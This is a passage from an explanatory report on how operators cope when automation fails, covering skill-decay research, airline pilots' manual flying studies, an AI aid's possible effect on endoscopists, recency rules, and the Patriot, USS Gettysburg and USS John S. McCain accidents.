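A rested controller who needs 40 seconds for each aircraft can keep up with one arrival a minute. If tiredness cuts the controller's speed to 57 percent, the level that the students' reasoning fell to on their first night, each aircraft takes 70 seconds and nine are waiting after an hour. The tired controller could keep up if arrivals slowed to one every 75 seconds. Adding a second controller would also work, provided the two could divide the work without spending much time coordinating.

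Reducing the load only works if somebody can control how fast the work arrives. An airport can hold aircraft on the ground, but the crew of flight 232 could not postpone the work of flying theirs. A training captain took over part of that work, so the flight does not show that a crew could last as long without help. Reducing the load would have helped the controller who was working from memory only briefly, because he could not see any aircraft.

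If people take turns, each working for a time w and then resting for a time r, covering one position continuously takes (w + r) / w people. Alternating half an hour on watch with half an hour off therefore takes two. That might prevent a vigilance decrement, but the command-post experiment suggests it wouldn't keep two people fit for work through a second night. They would also need time to sleep, so covering the position would take more people.

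In long episodes, then, endurance depends as much on how the organisation is staffed as on the individual. An organisation with enough ordinary people could keep a task going for several days, even where a team of exceptional people would be too small to do so.

Newark is limited evidence of how long people can work unaided, because the radar and radios came back within 90 seconds. In the year and a half since, the controllers have been doing their normal job with too few people. AVweb reports that on-time arrivals have remained at 75 percent even with the limit in place.

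The case does show that an organisation needs time to recover between episodes. After an outage of a minute and a half, five people were on leave for 45 days each, a total of 225 days of absence. FAA (2025) recorded another telecommunications failure at the same facility at about 3.55 a.m. on 9 May, 11 days after the first. It affected radar and communications, again for about 90 seconds.

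## How fast do skills fade when the machine does the work, and what preserves them?

The controllers at Newark guide aircraft every working day, so they are in practice when an outage happens. A long-haul pilot may land by hand only three or four times a month, and may not have navigated without a computer for years. In simulator studies, most airline pilots can still steer by hand, though less precisely than colleagues who have flown by hand more recently. Pilots make more serious mistakes when they have to navigate or diagnose a fault without the automation.

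### How quickly unused skills decay

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results covering 8,719 people. Each result compared people's performance at the end of training with their performance after a period without practice. To combine results from very different tasks, the researchers expressed the change in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another.

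| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

The tasks differ from row to row, so these averages don't show how any one skill declines over time. This difference is probably also why people seem to have lost more after two weeks than after two months. Half the results come from the first week, only three come from beyond a year, and most of the experiments took place in laboratories.

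After more than a year, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, which means that the average person scored below about 92 percent of the newly trained group. Arthur and colleagues misread this when they wrote that the average person performed at less than 92 percent of their earlier level, because the statistic doesn't measure what fraction of the skill is left.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) used far more data, 1,344 results from 457 reports, and treated time as a continuous variable. It found that each extra month without practice added 0.08 standard deviations to the loss of accuracy and 0.06 to the loss of speed. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

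Even a modest average loss at such a rate can greatly increase the number of backup operators who fall below a standard. If 5 percent of newly trained operators would fail a test, and everyone's score then fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, 8 percent would fail after three months and 25 percent after a year, assuming scores follow a normal distribution.

Pilots may decline more slowly than these rates suggest, because most people in the experiments had learned the task recently, whereas an airline captain has decades of practice. Captains also still use part of the skill when they fly. However, Tatel and Ackerman studied only skills that involve movement. Tatel (2023) explains in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind the later paper, that reciting the steps of a procedure would not count. The rates therefore don't cover a pilot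 working out which airspeed display to believe.

### Why steering lasts longer than procedure

Arthur and colleagues found that performance declined by an average of 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive tasks. A pilot could thus plausibly forget a procedure before forgetting how to hold a heading.

Practising continuous control involves a lot of repetition. A student who holds a heading for an hour makes hundreds of small corrections, while one who runs through a ten-step checklist five times practises each step only five times. Practice beyond basic competence, which psychologists call overlearning, tends to make a skill last longer.

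Steering also gives immediate feedback, so a pilot who is out of practice can regain some of the skill within minutes. But if the pilot forgets to set the final approach course, nothing may seem wrong until the aircraft is several miles off course.

A procedure can also fail because of one mistake. If a pilot has a 95 percent chance of remembering each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of remembering all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. By contrast, a pilot who gets 95 percent of steering corrections right will usually stay close to the intended path.

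Arthur and colleagues reported a result that seems to contradict this. The average loss was 1.04 for continuous tasks and 0.71 for fixed sequences, such as preflight checks, although they had expected people to forget fixed sequences faster. They suspected the mix of tasks was responsible. Their continuous category included problem solving as well as steering, and 85 of its 120 results came from cognitive tasks, compared with 24 of 58 for fixed sequences. It also had a larger share of tests that measured accuracy, which declined much more than speed.

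Their explanation is plausible. Applying their average losses to the two mixes of tasks gives an expected gap of about 0.12 from the cognitive tasks and 0.18 from the accuracy tests. If those effects are additive, they account for 0.30 of the observed gap of 0.33. This rough calculation suggests that the result provides little evidence about whether pilots forget checklists more slowly than steering.

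### What happens when pilots stop flying

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer measured skill decay directly in a study published in 1971. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes how they trained pilots to proficiency on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls had held up surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations.

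Because the pilots had been tested before the break, the researchers could attribute the change to the time away more confidently than if they had compared different pilots. But airline pilots who use automation are still in the cockpit, watching the computer do a task they once did themselves, and they may keep some of the skill if they follow its work closely.

*Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a technical report on US research that ended in 2024, compares airline pilots who were still flying with others who had stopped. The 24 pilots flew seven scenarios in a Boeing 737 or Airbus A320 simulator. Eight met the US requirement for recent experience, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had been away for 12 to 24 months.

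The pilots who had been away longest gathered information, combined it and made estimates slightly less often, and these skills seemed more vulnerable than predicting, planning and communicating. Knowledge of how the autopilot, flight director and flight management system work together seemed to fade more than other knowledge. So a pilot returning from a long break may have trouble both using the automation and flying without it.

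With only eight pilots in each group, a few unusually good or bad performers could change the comparison. Each pilot was tested only after the break, so some of the differences may have existed before it. The researchers concluded that time away was not the only cause of the weaknesses they found.

### How well working airline pilots fly by hand

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, tested 30 US airline pilots during their regular training. They flew a take-off, a landing approach, a holding pattern, a missed approach (breaking off a landing and climbing away) and a take-off with an engine failure. They had no autothrottle, flight director or map, and used only "raw data", the basic readings of heading, speed, height and attitude. Nobody briefed them on the manoeuvres beforehand.

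A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 met the standard for an airline transport licence. The average grade was below 4 on all five manoeuvres, ranging from less than 2.4 for the holding pattern, which pilots rarely fly this way, to 3.2 for the take-off. All 30 pilots had agreed at least somewhat that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data, so their confidence was a poor guide to their performance.

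The grades show that these pilots performed below the standard, but not how much their skills had declined, because Gillen had no earlier grades for them and no comparison group that flew regularly without automation. He expected pilots of smaller airliners to do better, because they take off and land much more often, but found no significant difference. With only 12 pilots of large airliners and a five-point scale, he could easily have missed a real one.

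Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots on different skills separately. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, including 623 in the preceding year. Eleven said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off, but only two did so with the flight director off as well. None practised navigating with radio beacons alone.

The pilots handled the controls fairly well. When they flew the arrival on raw data, they left the assigned course in 1 of 48 cases, strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 7, and strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in 5. With full automation, the figures were 0, 4 and 1. These differences were not statistically significant, though a study of 16 pilots cannot rule out a moderate decline.

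Partial automation could be harder to manage than none. During the missed approach, the pilots failed to meet 12 of 32 speed targets when they steered by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on, but 2 of 32 when they flew on raw data with both off. Pilots who practise with only the autopilot off are therefore learning a somewhat different task from the one they would face if all the automation failed.

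The pilots did much worse at navigation. Without the flight management computer, only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Four set the wrong final approach course, seven misjudged the point at which to break off the approach, three descended below the permitted minimum, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Most could still tune and use the radio equipment, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next.

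The researchers also switched off the automatic fault warnings and introduced instrument failures. In one failure, every airspeed display was wrong, much as on Air France flight 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stick shaker. Fourteen lowered the nose when it first went off, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set it off no more than twice, while the others set it off 4 to 13 times.

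Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stick shaker more often (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who don't follow what the automation is doing may lose the skills it replaces. The data are also consistent with some pilots being less attentive, both when watching the automation and when flying without it.

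These results show that thousands of hours in the cockpit had not kept the pilots ready for the task. They don't show how much the pilots had forgotten, because the researchers did not know how well the pilots had once navigated. The airport was also new to most of them, and the other pilot had instructions not to point out mistakes.

### Recent practice and precise flying

In a 2010 simulator study, Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues measured the flight path itself and found that airline pilots' manual handling was related to their recent flying experience. In a 2009 analysis, Ebbatson had found that flying in the preceding few weeks mattered more than total career hours.

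*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested 27 long-haul captains in an Airbus A340 simulator and 30 short-haul first officers in an A320. The pilots were chosen at random because volunteers might be unusually confident or skilled. The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the first officers 16.6. After a missed approach, the autopilot stopped working and the pilot had to land by hand on raw data.

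The airline's limit was one dot on the display that shows how far the aircraft is from the ideal approach path. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers exceeded it. If the two groups were equally skilled, the captains would do worse by at least this much about one time in 20 by chance. The captains' average deviation was more than twice the first officers', which is much clearer evidence of a difference.

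But the captains were also 20 years older on average, had left flight school much earlier, and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy. The researchers deliberately compared extreme groups, so they could not isolate the effect of recent practice.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, used a better design. They tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups: captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. This let them compare pilots of the same rank who had different amounts of practice. Fleet type was the strongest predictor of accuracy, with long-haul pilots flying less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school.

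This is the best evidence here that routine long-haul work weakens precise hand-flying. But nobody assigned pilots to fleets at random, and long-haul crews differ in other ways, such as the aircraft they fly and how often they cross time zones. To isolate the effect of practice, an airline could give some randomly chosen long-haul pilots extra hand-flying and test everyone again a few months later.

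### Mostly intact or eroded?

Casner and colleagues call pilots' control skills "mostly intact", while Haslbeck and Hoermann conclude that these skills can erode, but they disagree less than this wording suggests.

| Study | Pilots | What they had to do | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mengelkoch and colleagues | Trained, then no flying for 4 months | Fly on instruments | Change since training | Control held up, procedures did not |
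| Gillen | 30 working US airline pilots | Five manoeuvres on raw data | Licensing standard | Average below standard on all five |
| Casner and colleagues | 16 working 747 pilots | Steer, navigate and diagnose faults | Large deviations and missed steps | Steering mostly sound, navigation and diagnosis poor |
| Haslbeck and colleagues | 57 working pilots | Approach on raw data | Deviation from the ideal path | 9 outside limits, 7 of them long-haul captains |
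| Haslbeck and Hoermann | 126 working pilots | Approach on raw data | Deviation from the ideal path | Long-haul pilots less accurate |

Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, so a pilot could drift twice as far as a well-practised colleague and still pass. The Airbus study set a stricter limit of one dot, and 20 of the 27 captains still stayed within it, so most had kept the basic skill.

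The pilots differed too. The 747 pilots had all practised raw-data flying thoroughly in their early training, and most sometimes flew without the autopilot. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result may not apply to future pilots if flight schools emphasise basic control less. Bainbridge had a similar worry about process plants.

These pilots can usually steer, but many do it less precisely than they should, and they are less dependable at working out where they are or what has failed. No pilot in these studies had to hold an airliner level at high altitude for hours, so a good result on a landing approach doesn't show that a crew could fly by hand from mid-ocean to Dublin.

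### Doctors who work with an AI aid

One comparison from outside aviation is colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Gan and Gan report that Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied several centres before and after they introduced an AI aid for spotting adenomas. In procedures done without the aid, the adenoma detection rate (the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one) fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a relative fall of about a fifth.

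A loss of skill would explain the fall, but so might other changes. The study was observational, so the patients examined without the AI may have differed before and after its introduction. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 40 percent of older patients and 20 percent of younger ones. If the share of older patients dropped from 42 to 12 percent, the overall rate would fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent even if no doctor had lost any skill. That is a very large change in the mix of patients, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall.

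The doctors may also have made less effort, or searched less carefully because they had grown used to the aid pointing things out. In that case, a reminder might restore their performance at once, while a lost skill would take practice to rebuild. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by testing the same doctors on the same recorded procedures before and after they used the aid, alongside similar doctors who never used it.

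### Rules that require recent practice

Regulators can require practice before there is conclusive evidence of skill loss. US airline pilots must make three take-offs and landings within 90 days, and the rule for reactor operators is more demanding. As Gan and Gan explain, a licensed operator keeps active status by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift duties under supervision before returning to normal work.

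The nuclear rules also require an annual operating test and annual practice of specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. These requirements matter because an operator could complete seven shifts without handling a fault.

The pilots' rule is easy to check, but the Airbus study suggests that it doesn't ensure precise hand-flying. The long-haul captains made 3.4 landings in 30 days, a rate of about ten in 90 days and more than three times the minimum, yet a quarter of them went outside the approach limits. They also had four simulator sessions a year, though their last two had focused more on decisions than on handling.

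Counting hours has the same weakness. The 747 pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in a year, about 12 a week, but none had practised navigating by radio beacon. Hours and landings measure time spent in the job. To ensure that pilots have the skill they need when automation fails, a rule would have to specify the task, the conditions and the standard, such as flying an unannounced raw-data approach to within one dot.

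Short gaps between practice sessions are still useful if the sessions cover the right task. At Tatel and Ackerman's rate, accuracy falls by about a quarter of a standard deviation after three months without practice and by almost a whole one after a year. Ninety days is therefore a reasonable starting interval for motor skills, but there is no similarly good estimate for diagnosing faults.

### Encouraging pilots to fly by hand

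In 2013 the FAA cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged US airlines to include manual flying in both training and normal flights. It reasoned that continuous use of automation doesn't reinforce manual skills. Later that year, a joint government-industry working group also recommended giving pilots opportunities to practise.

According to Gan and Gan, a review three years later by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient in manual flight. The agency was also poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually, so it could not tell whether they were getting more of the practice it had encouraged.

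The FAA issued another alert on manual proficiency in 2017 and a circular on managing the flight path in 2022, both listed in Leonidov's *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*. According to Halldale's trade press article *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), the FAA now advises giving pilots more opportunities to fly manually, under airline policies that are not too prescriptive. In June 2025, EASA updated its own bulletin, which recommends that pilots assess the risk before flying manually.

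A working paper for the 2019 assembly of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describes US rules that require training in manual flight. According to the paper, the United States and Canada took up the research because early studies had pointed to possible skill loss.

Not all airlines have followed the advice. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* describes a 2019 survey by the airline trade association IATA in which only 36 percent of responding pilots said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions. Ninety-two percent thought training should put more emphasis on unexpected changes between automatic and manual flight.

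Halldale describes a survey in which Sunjoo Advani, a training specialist, questioned heads of training and chief pilots at 23 airlines. Advani presented the results in work developed with the FAA's Kathy Abbott. Thirty percent admitted they knew little about how well their pilots flew manually. Most favoured practice on normal flights. With so few airlines, each answer shifts the result by more than four percentage points, and managers may give a more favourable picture than line pilots would.

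Several respondents said pilots avoid hand-flying because the airline's flight-data monitoring, which automatically flags unusual manoeuvres, might record a mistake. This discourages the pilots who most need practice. An airline could still use the data to find unsafe flights but agree not to penalise pilots for small deviations during planned practice.

### Practising with passengers on board

Hand-flying on a passenger flight gives pilots frequent practice in real weather and traffic, but it adds some risk. The pilot flying has less attention for everything else, and the other pilot has to monitor more closely. In a simulator, a crew can make a serious mistake without hurting anyone.

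Whether practice on normal flights is worth the risk depends on how much it improves the handling of real failures. Suppose a pilot makes 12 practice approaches a year and experiences a real failure once in ten years. If practice reduces the chance that the failure ends in an accident from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, it prevents one accident per 10,000 pilot-years. Pilots would make 120,000 practice approaches in that time, so the practice is worthwhile only if each approach adds less than a 1 in 120,000 chance of an accident.

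An airline can lower the added risk by having pilots practise in daylight and good weather, with little traffic. Manual approaches in these conditions are a sensible form of routine practice because the crew can turn the automation back on if the work becomes too demanding, and no extra flights are needed. But this practice does not prepare pilots well for an automation failure in cloud at night.

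Pilots also need to turn off the flight director when they practice. With it on, they don't have to work out the correction from the instruments, and Casner and colleagues think hand-flying this way probably doesn't keep instrument scanning sharp. If an airline logs every approach flown without an autopilot as manual, it will overestimate how much raw-data practice its crews get.

A simulator is the best place to practise high-altitude flying. Airliners in cruise are spaced closely in altitude, which leaves little room for a pilot to practise holding altitude by hand. Crews also can't safely practise with false airspeed readings on a passenger flight.

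Advani considers simulators forgiving, and they build confidence less effectively than flying in real conditions. The exercises can also become too familiar. In the 747 experiment, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument indications in training handled the three failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that training may cover only a few well-known faults, so instructors would need to vary the faults.

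Pilots can practice some skills without a full simulator. Casner and colleagues point to evidence that computer-based trainers can help maintain navigation and other cognitive skills. They also suggest that pilots follow the automation more actively, such as by working out the next course or descent point before checking the computer's answer. This adds almost no expense, but the researchers question how long anyone can stay focused on a system that rarely fails.

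Leonidov proposes combining simulator training with manual flying on normal flights when conditions are safe. An airline could use the strengths of each by having pilots fly frequent raw-data approaches in good weather on normal flights and saving simulator time for high-altitude flying and unexpected faults.

An airline that introduces regular hand-flying could check the results with the kind of data Gillen used, grades from manoeuvres that pilots fly without a briefing at the start of a training session. The first attempt matters most because a crew that loses its automation over the ocean gets no rehearsal. If the grades improved after the change, and improved more than those of a similar group without regular hand-flying, the airline would have good evidence that the practice worked.

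## What happened when air defence and naval crews could not rely on their systems?

Researchers test airline pilots in simulators with the automation switched off, but armed forces rarely publish such tests, so most of the public evidence about military crews comes from accident investigations. In three American cases, crews shot down friendly aircraft or turned their ship into the path of a tanker. The crews misunderstood what the automation was doing or how far they could trust it; the automation had not simply stopped working in any of the cases. They had too little training, or too little practice together, to recognise this in time.

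### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both shootdowns. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. The Army asked his laboratory to assess what had gone wrong.

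In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer helps the crew track and identify targets, but it can't fire until an operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so a missile will launch if the crew hesitates. An operator can still abort a missile in flight.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, where the radar picture is more cluttered and friendly aircraft also fly. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. Units began using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through every step of an engagement. Hawley thinks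 the experience left the Army overconfident, and in 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the risks of relying on automation in air defence.

In the Tornado shootdown, the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The rules of engagement allowed a unit to defend itself against such a missile, and the unit fired. Someone in the crew would have had to doubt the classification to prevent this, but the Army had taught crews to trust the system without question.

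Commanders then looked for a way to check a target before the system fired. They kept the Patriots in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone made it ready again.

The F-18 shootdown happened under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track on the radar. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for a possible engagement. But the units under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. According to Hawley, the director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. As the interceptor approached the place where the ballistic missile should have been, its seeker found the F-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew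 for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

The crews could still have intervened by hand. The director could have left the launchers on standby or ordered the units into semi-automatic mode first, and someone could have aborted the missile after launch. But they had little time, since a ballistic missile travelling at 1,500 m/s, for example, covers 60 kilometres in 40 seconds. An Army board still decided there had been enough evidence to abort after the launch, and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

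The standby arrangement gave commanders their second look, but it also meant that an ordinary preparatory order could trigger a launch. A safeguard improvised during a war can lead to new mistakes, particularly if nobody has practised using it.

Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, and even a very accurate system can produce a ratio like that. Suppose 10,000 friendly flights pass within range, the system mistakes one in 5,000 of them for a missile, and nine real missiles arrive. The system would handle 99.98 percent of the friendly flights correctly, but two of its 11 engagements would be against friendly aircraft. An operator told only that the system is almost always right would have no reason to expect errors in nearly one in five engagements.

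### An operator who cannot intervene

After the 1991 war, the Army reduced the experience and training of its Patriot crews. Hawley writes that training focused on certifying people quickly so they could join the crew rotation. The Army's own board criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Crews rehearsed standard engagements and could carry out the steps, but had little practice with ambiguous tracks.

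Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". An operator with the authority to stop a launch can use it only if they suspect that the track is wrong, know which mode each unit is in, and act within seconds. Otherwise, the system will fire at the same targets as it would with nobody at the console. US rules require "positive human control" of such weapons, but in Hawley's experience, having a person at the controls has been enough to satisfy them.

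Hawley's claim fits the Tornado shootdown well, since the crew accepted the computer's classification. It fits the F-18 shootdown less well, because the launchers were on standby and would not have fired without the director's order, so having a person who misunderstood the system was worse than having no person at all. Hawley based his judgement on long experience, not an experiment. To test it, the Army would have to compare how often well-trained crews, poorly trained crews and the computer alone fire at friendly aircraft in the same simulated attacks.

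More training might not be enough. Hawley writes that he is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be, because people are poor at supervising a system that rarely requires them to act. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, whose command included the Army's air defence school, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The vigilance decrement is part of this problem, but even a fully alert crew has to understand what it sees during that minute.

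After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, prohibited their crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Crews often had too little time to get permission during a ballistic missile attack, so the rule protected friendly aircraft by largely giving up missile defence. The Patriots did not need to shoot down any more missiles after that.

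The Army later added more oversight of the decision to fire, put similar incidents into its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But according to Hawley's 2017 account, training was not much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred when the Army tested software upgrades, particularly in situations operators had not trained for. These tests support his view that drills alone are poor preparation, and they are useful because they provide evidence from outside the confusion of a single war. However, Hawley had predicted the problem 11 years before the shootdowns, so he is not a neutral judge of its cause.

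### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down one F/A-18F Super Hornet and narrowly missed another as they returned to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier's strike group, the ships and aircraft that operate with the carrier. The Navy released its investigation a year later, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) briefly summarises it. *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, from the defence news site TWZ, quotes the full report at length, as does the newspaper Air Force Times.

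The ship relied on two systems to recognise friendly aircraft, and both had been unreliable for weeks. One was Link 16, a data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The other was identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends out a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a coded reply. According to TWZ, the IFF equipment sometimes displayed out-of-date information or failed to match these replies with the ship's other tracking data.

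On the evening of the accident, the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The Gettysburg had not taken part in the planning, and the air wing's air defence briefing did not reach every unit. Link 16 went down for about three hours. The Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the Navy expected, so commanders switched some of the attacking jets to defending the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to say he was concerned.

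As the jets returned, people on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had just taken over in the combat information centre, from which the crew fights the ship, and did not know about the IFF fault. The crew had also reduced the main radar's coverage so that the ship's helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar. The Super Hornets appeared on the screens as unknown contacts, and the crew mistook the first for an anti-ship cruise missile.

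The Gettysburg fired its two missiles between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. universal time, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea. The two people in the first jet saw one missile turn towards them and ejected before it exploded. The crew of the second jet accelerated, and the other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

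Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times quotes investigators as finding that the battle watch captain, a supervising officer, then gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes. The missiles had left the ship about a minute apart, so the order had to come within about a minute of the first launch to prevent the second.

### Equipment failure and crew failure on the Gettysburg

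The table sets the equipment problems beside the failures of the crew and the strike group.

| Equipment problem | Related failure by people |
|---|---|
| IFF did not reliably identify friendly aircraft | The strike group left the faults largely unaddressed, and nobody told the new watch |
| Link 16 was degraded and had been down that evening | The crew expected it to be working properly |
| The radar aircraft's own radar was faulty | The crew misidentified the jets despite other evidence that they were friendly |
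| None | The cruiser was absent from the planning, and the briefing did not reach every unit |
| None | People missed or ignored calls to cease fire |

Working IFF equipment would probably have marked the jets as friendly, and a crew that knew the equipment was faulty would have had good reason to check an unknown contact another way. Either could have prevented the shootdown, so the accident required both failures, and it makes no sense to divide the blame into percentages.

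Some evidence suggests that the equipment fault was not enough by itself to explain what happened. TWZ quotes a Navy officer as saying that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the sustained fighting. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system, which these ships use to track and engage targets, and has started 15 training initiatives.

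The crew could still have radioed the carrier to ask whether any aircraft were in the air, though the carrier and the cruiser had already given the returning pilots conflicting information. An anti-ship missile flying at, for example, 250 m/s covers 25 kilometres in 100 seconds, so a crew that thinks one is coming has a minute or two to check. The strike group, however, had weeks to repair the IFF equipment or warn everyone who depended on it. A longer radar range might have given the crew another minute, but with a proper briefing at the change of watch, they would have known before any contact appeared that an unknown aircraft might be friendly.

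The investigators held the captain responsible and found his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They also found that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that his team could not help him regain his understanding of the situation. The Navy relieved him in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the combined risk from the strike group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency.

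Skill decay alone does not explain the shootdown. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group for only seven of the previous 45 days. One official told investigators that he would have liked a joint exercise of more than two days, because the group had to move from one item to the next without learning from what went wrong. A crew can be well practised on its own ship and still not know how the carrier's air wing returns its aircraft to the carrier. The investigators found the watchstanders' proficiency deficient, but that does not show that their skills had declined.

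### USS John S. McCain

The destroyer John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait before dawn on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The crew believed the ship had lost steering, but the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) states that steering was available throughout. Control had moved to another station on the bridge without anyone noticing.

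The ship was overtaking slower traffic at about 18 knots. The helmsman was controlling both the rudders and the propellers from a touch-screen console. The captain saw him struggling and ordered a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take over the propellers from the next station. The times in the table come from GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, and the trade magazine Professional Mariner, which both drew on the NTSB's report. The table's other details come from the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*.

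| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 5.20 a.m. | The captain orders the crew to split the controls. |
| 5.20.39 | Steering moves to the lee helm station by mistake. The rudders return from 3 degrees right to the centre, and the ship starts to turn left. |
| About 5.21 | The helmsman reports that he has lost steering. |
| About 5.22 | The captain orders the ship to slow down. The lee helmsman slows only the left propeller, and the right one keeps its speed for another 68 seconds, which tightens the turn. |
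| After 5.23 | Steering control moves between the bridge and a compartment at the stern for 26 seconds. The rudders briefly swing far to the left. |
| Less than a minute before the collision | The crew regains control and turns the rudders to the right. |
| 5.23.58 | The tanker's bow hits the destroyer's left side. |

The crew had 3 minutes and 19 seconds from the mistaken transfer to the collision. At the start, the tanker was about a third of a mile away, which a ship at 18 knots covers in roughly a minute.

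A large red button on the console would have returned steering to the helmsman, but nobody pressed it. The NTSB found that pressing it would probably have avoided the collision, according to the boating magazine PassageMaker, which reprinted the board's findings. *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's commentary on the two official reports, explains that the helmsman thought the button would send control to the stern. The officer in charge of the watch skipped that step of the emergency procedure because she believed the steering was still in backup manual mode, but the mistaken transfer had changed the mode.

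Backup manual mode also made the mistake possible, because it let one station take control of the steering alone. The computer-assisted modes guarded against this by requiring people at both stations to act before steering could move from one to the other. The captain preferred backup manual mode because he thought it gave a more direct connection to the steering, and captains of similar ships had told him they preferred it too. The NTSB recommended that these destroyers use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency.

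The crew's training had not prepared them to transfer control. Several sailors at the controls were on temporary assignment from the cruiser Antietam, which had a different steering system, and the helmsman had been in the Navy for only six months. According to Soule, the ship's qualification process did not require sailors to demonstrate that they could transfer steering or propeller control between stations, and the written procedures did not explain how. The problem was therefore mostly a lack of instruction rather than skill decay.

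Fatigue made it harder to recover. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the lee helmsman said he had not slept at all that night. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures.

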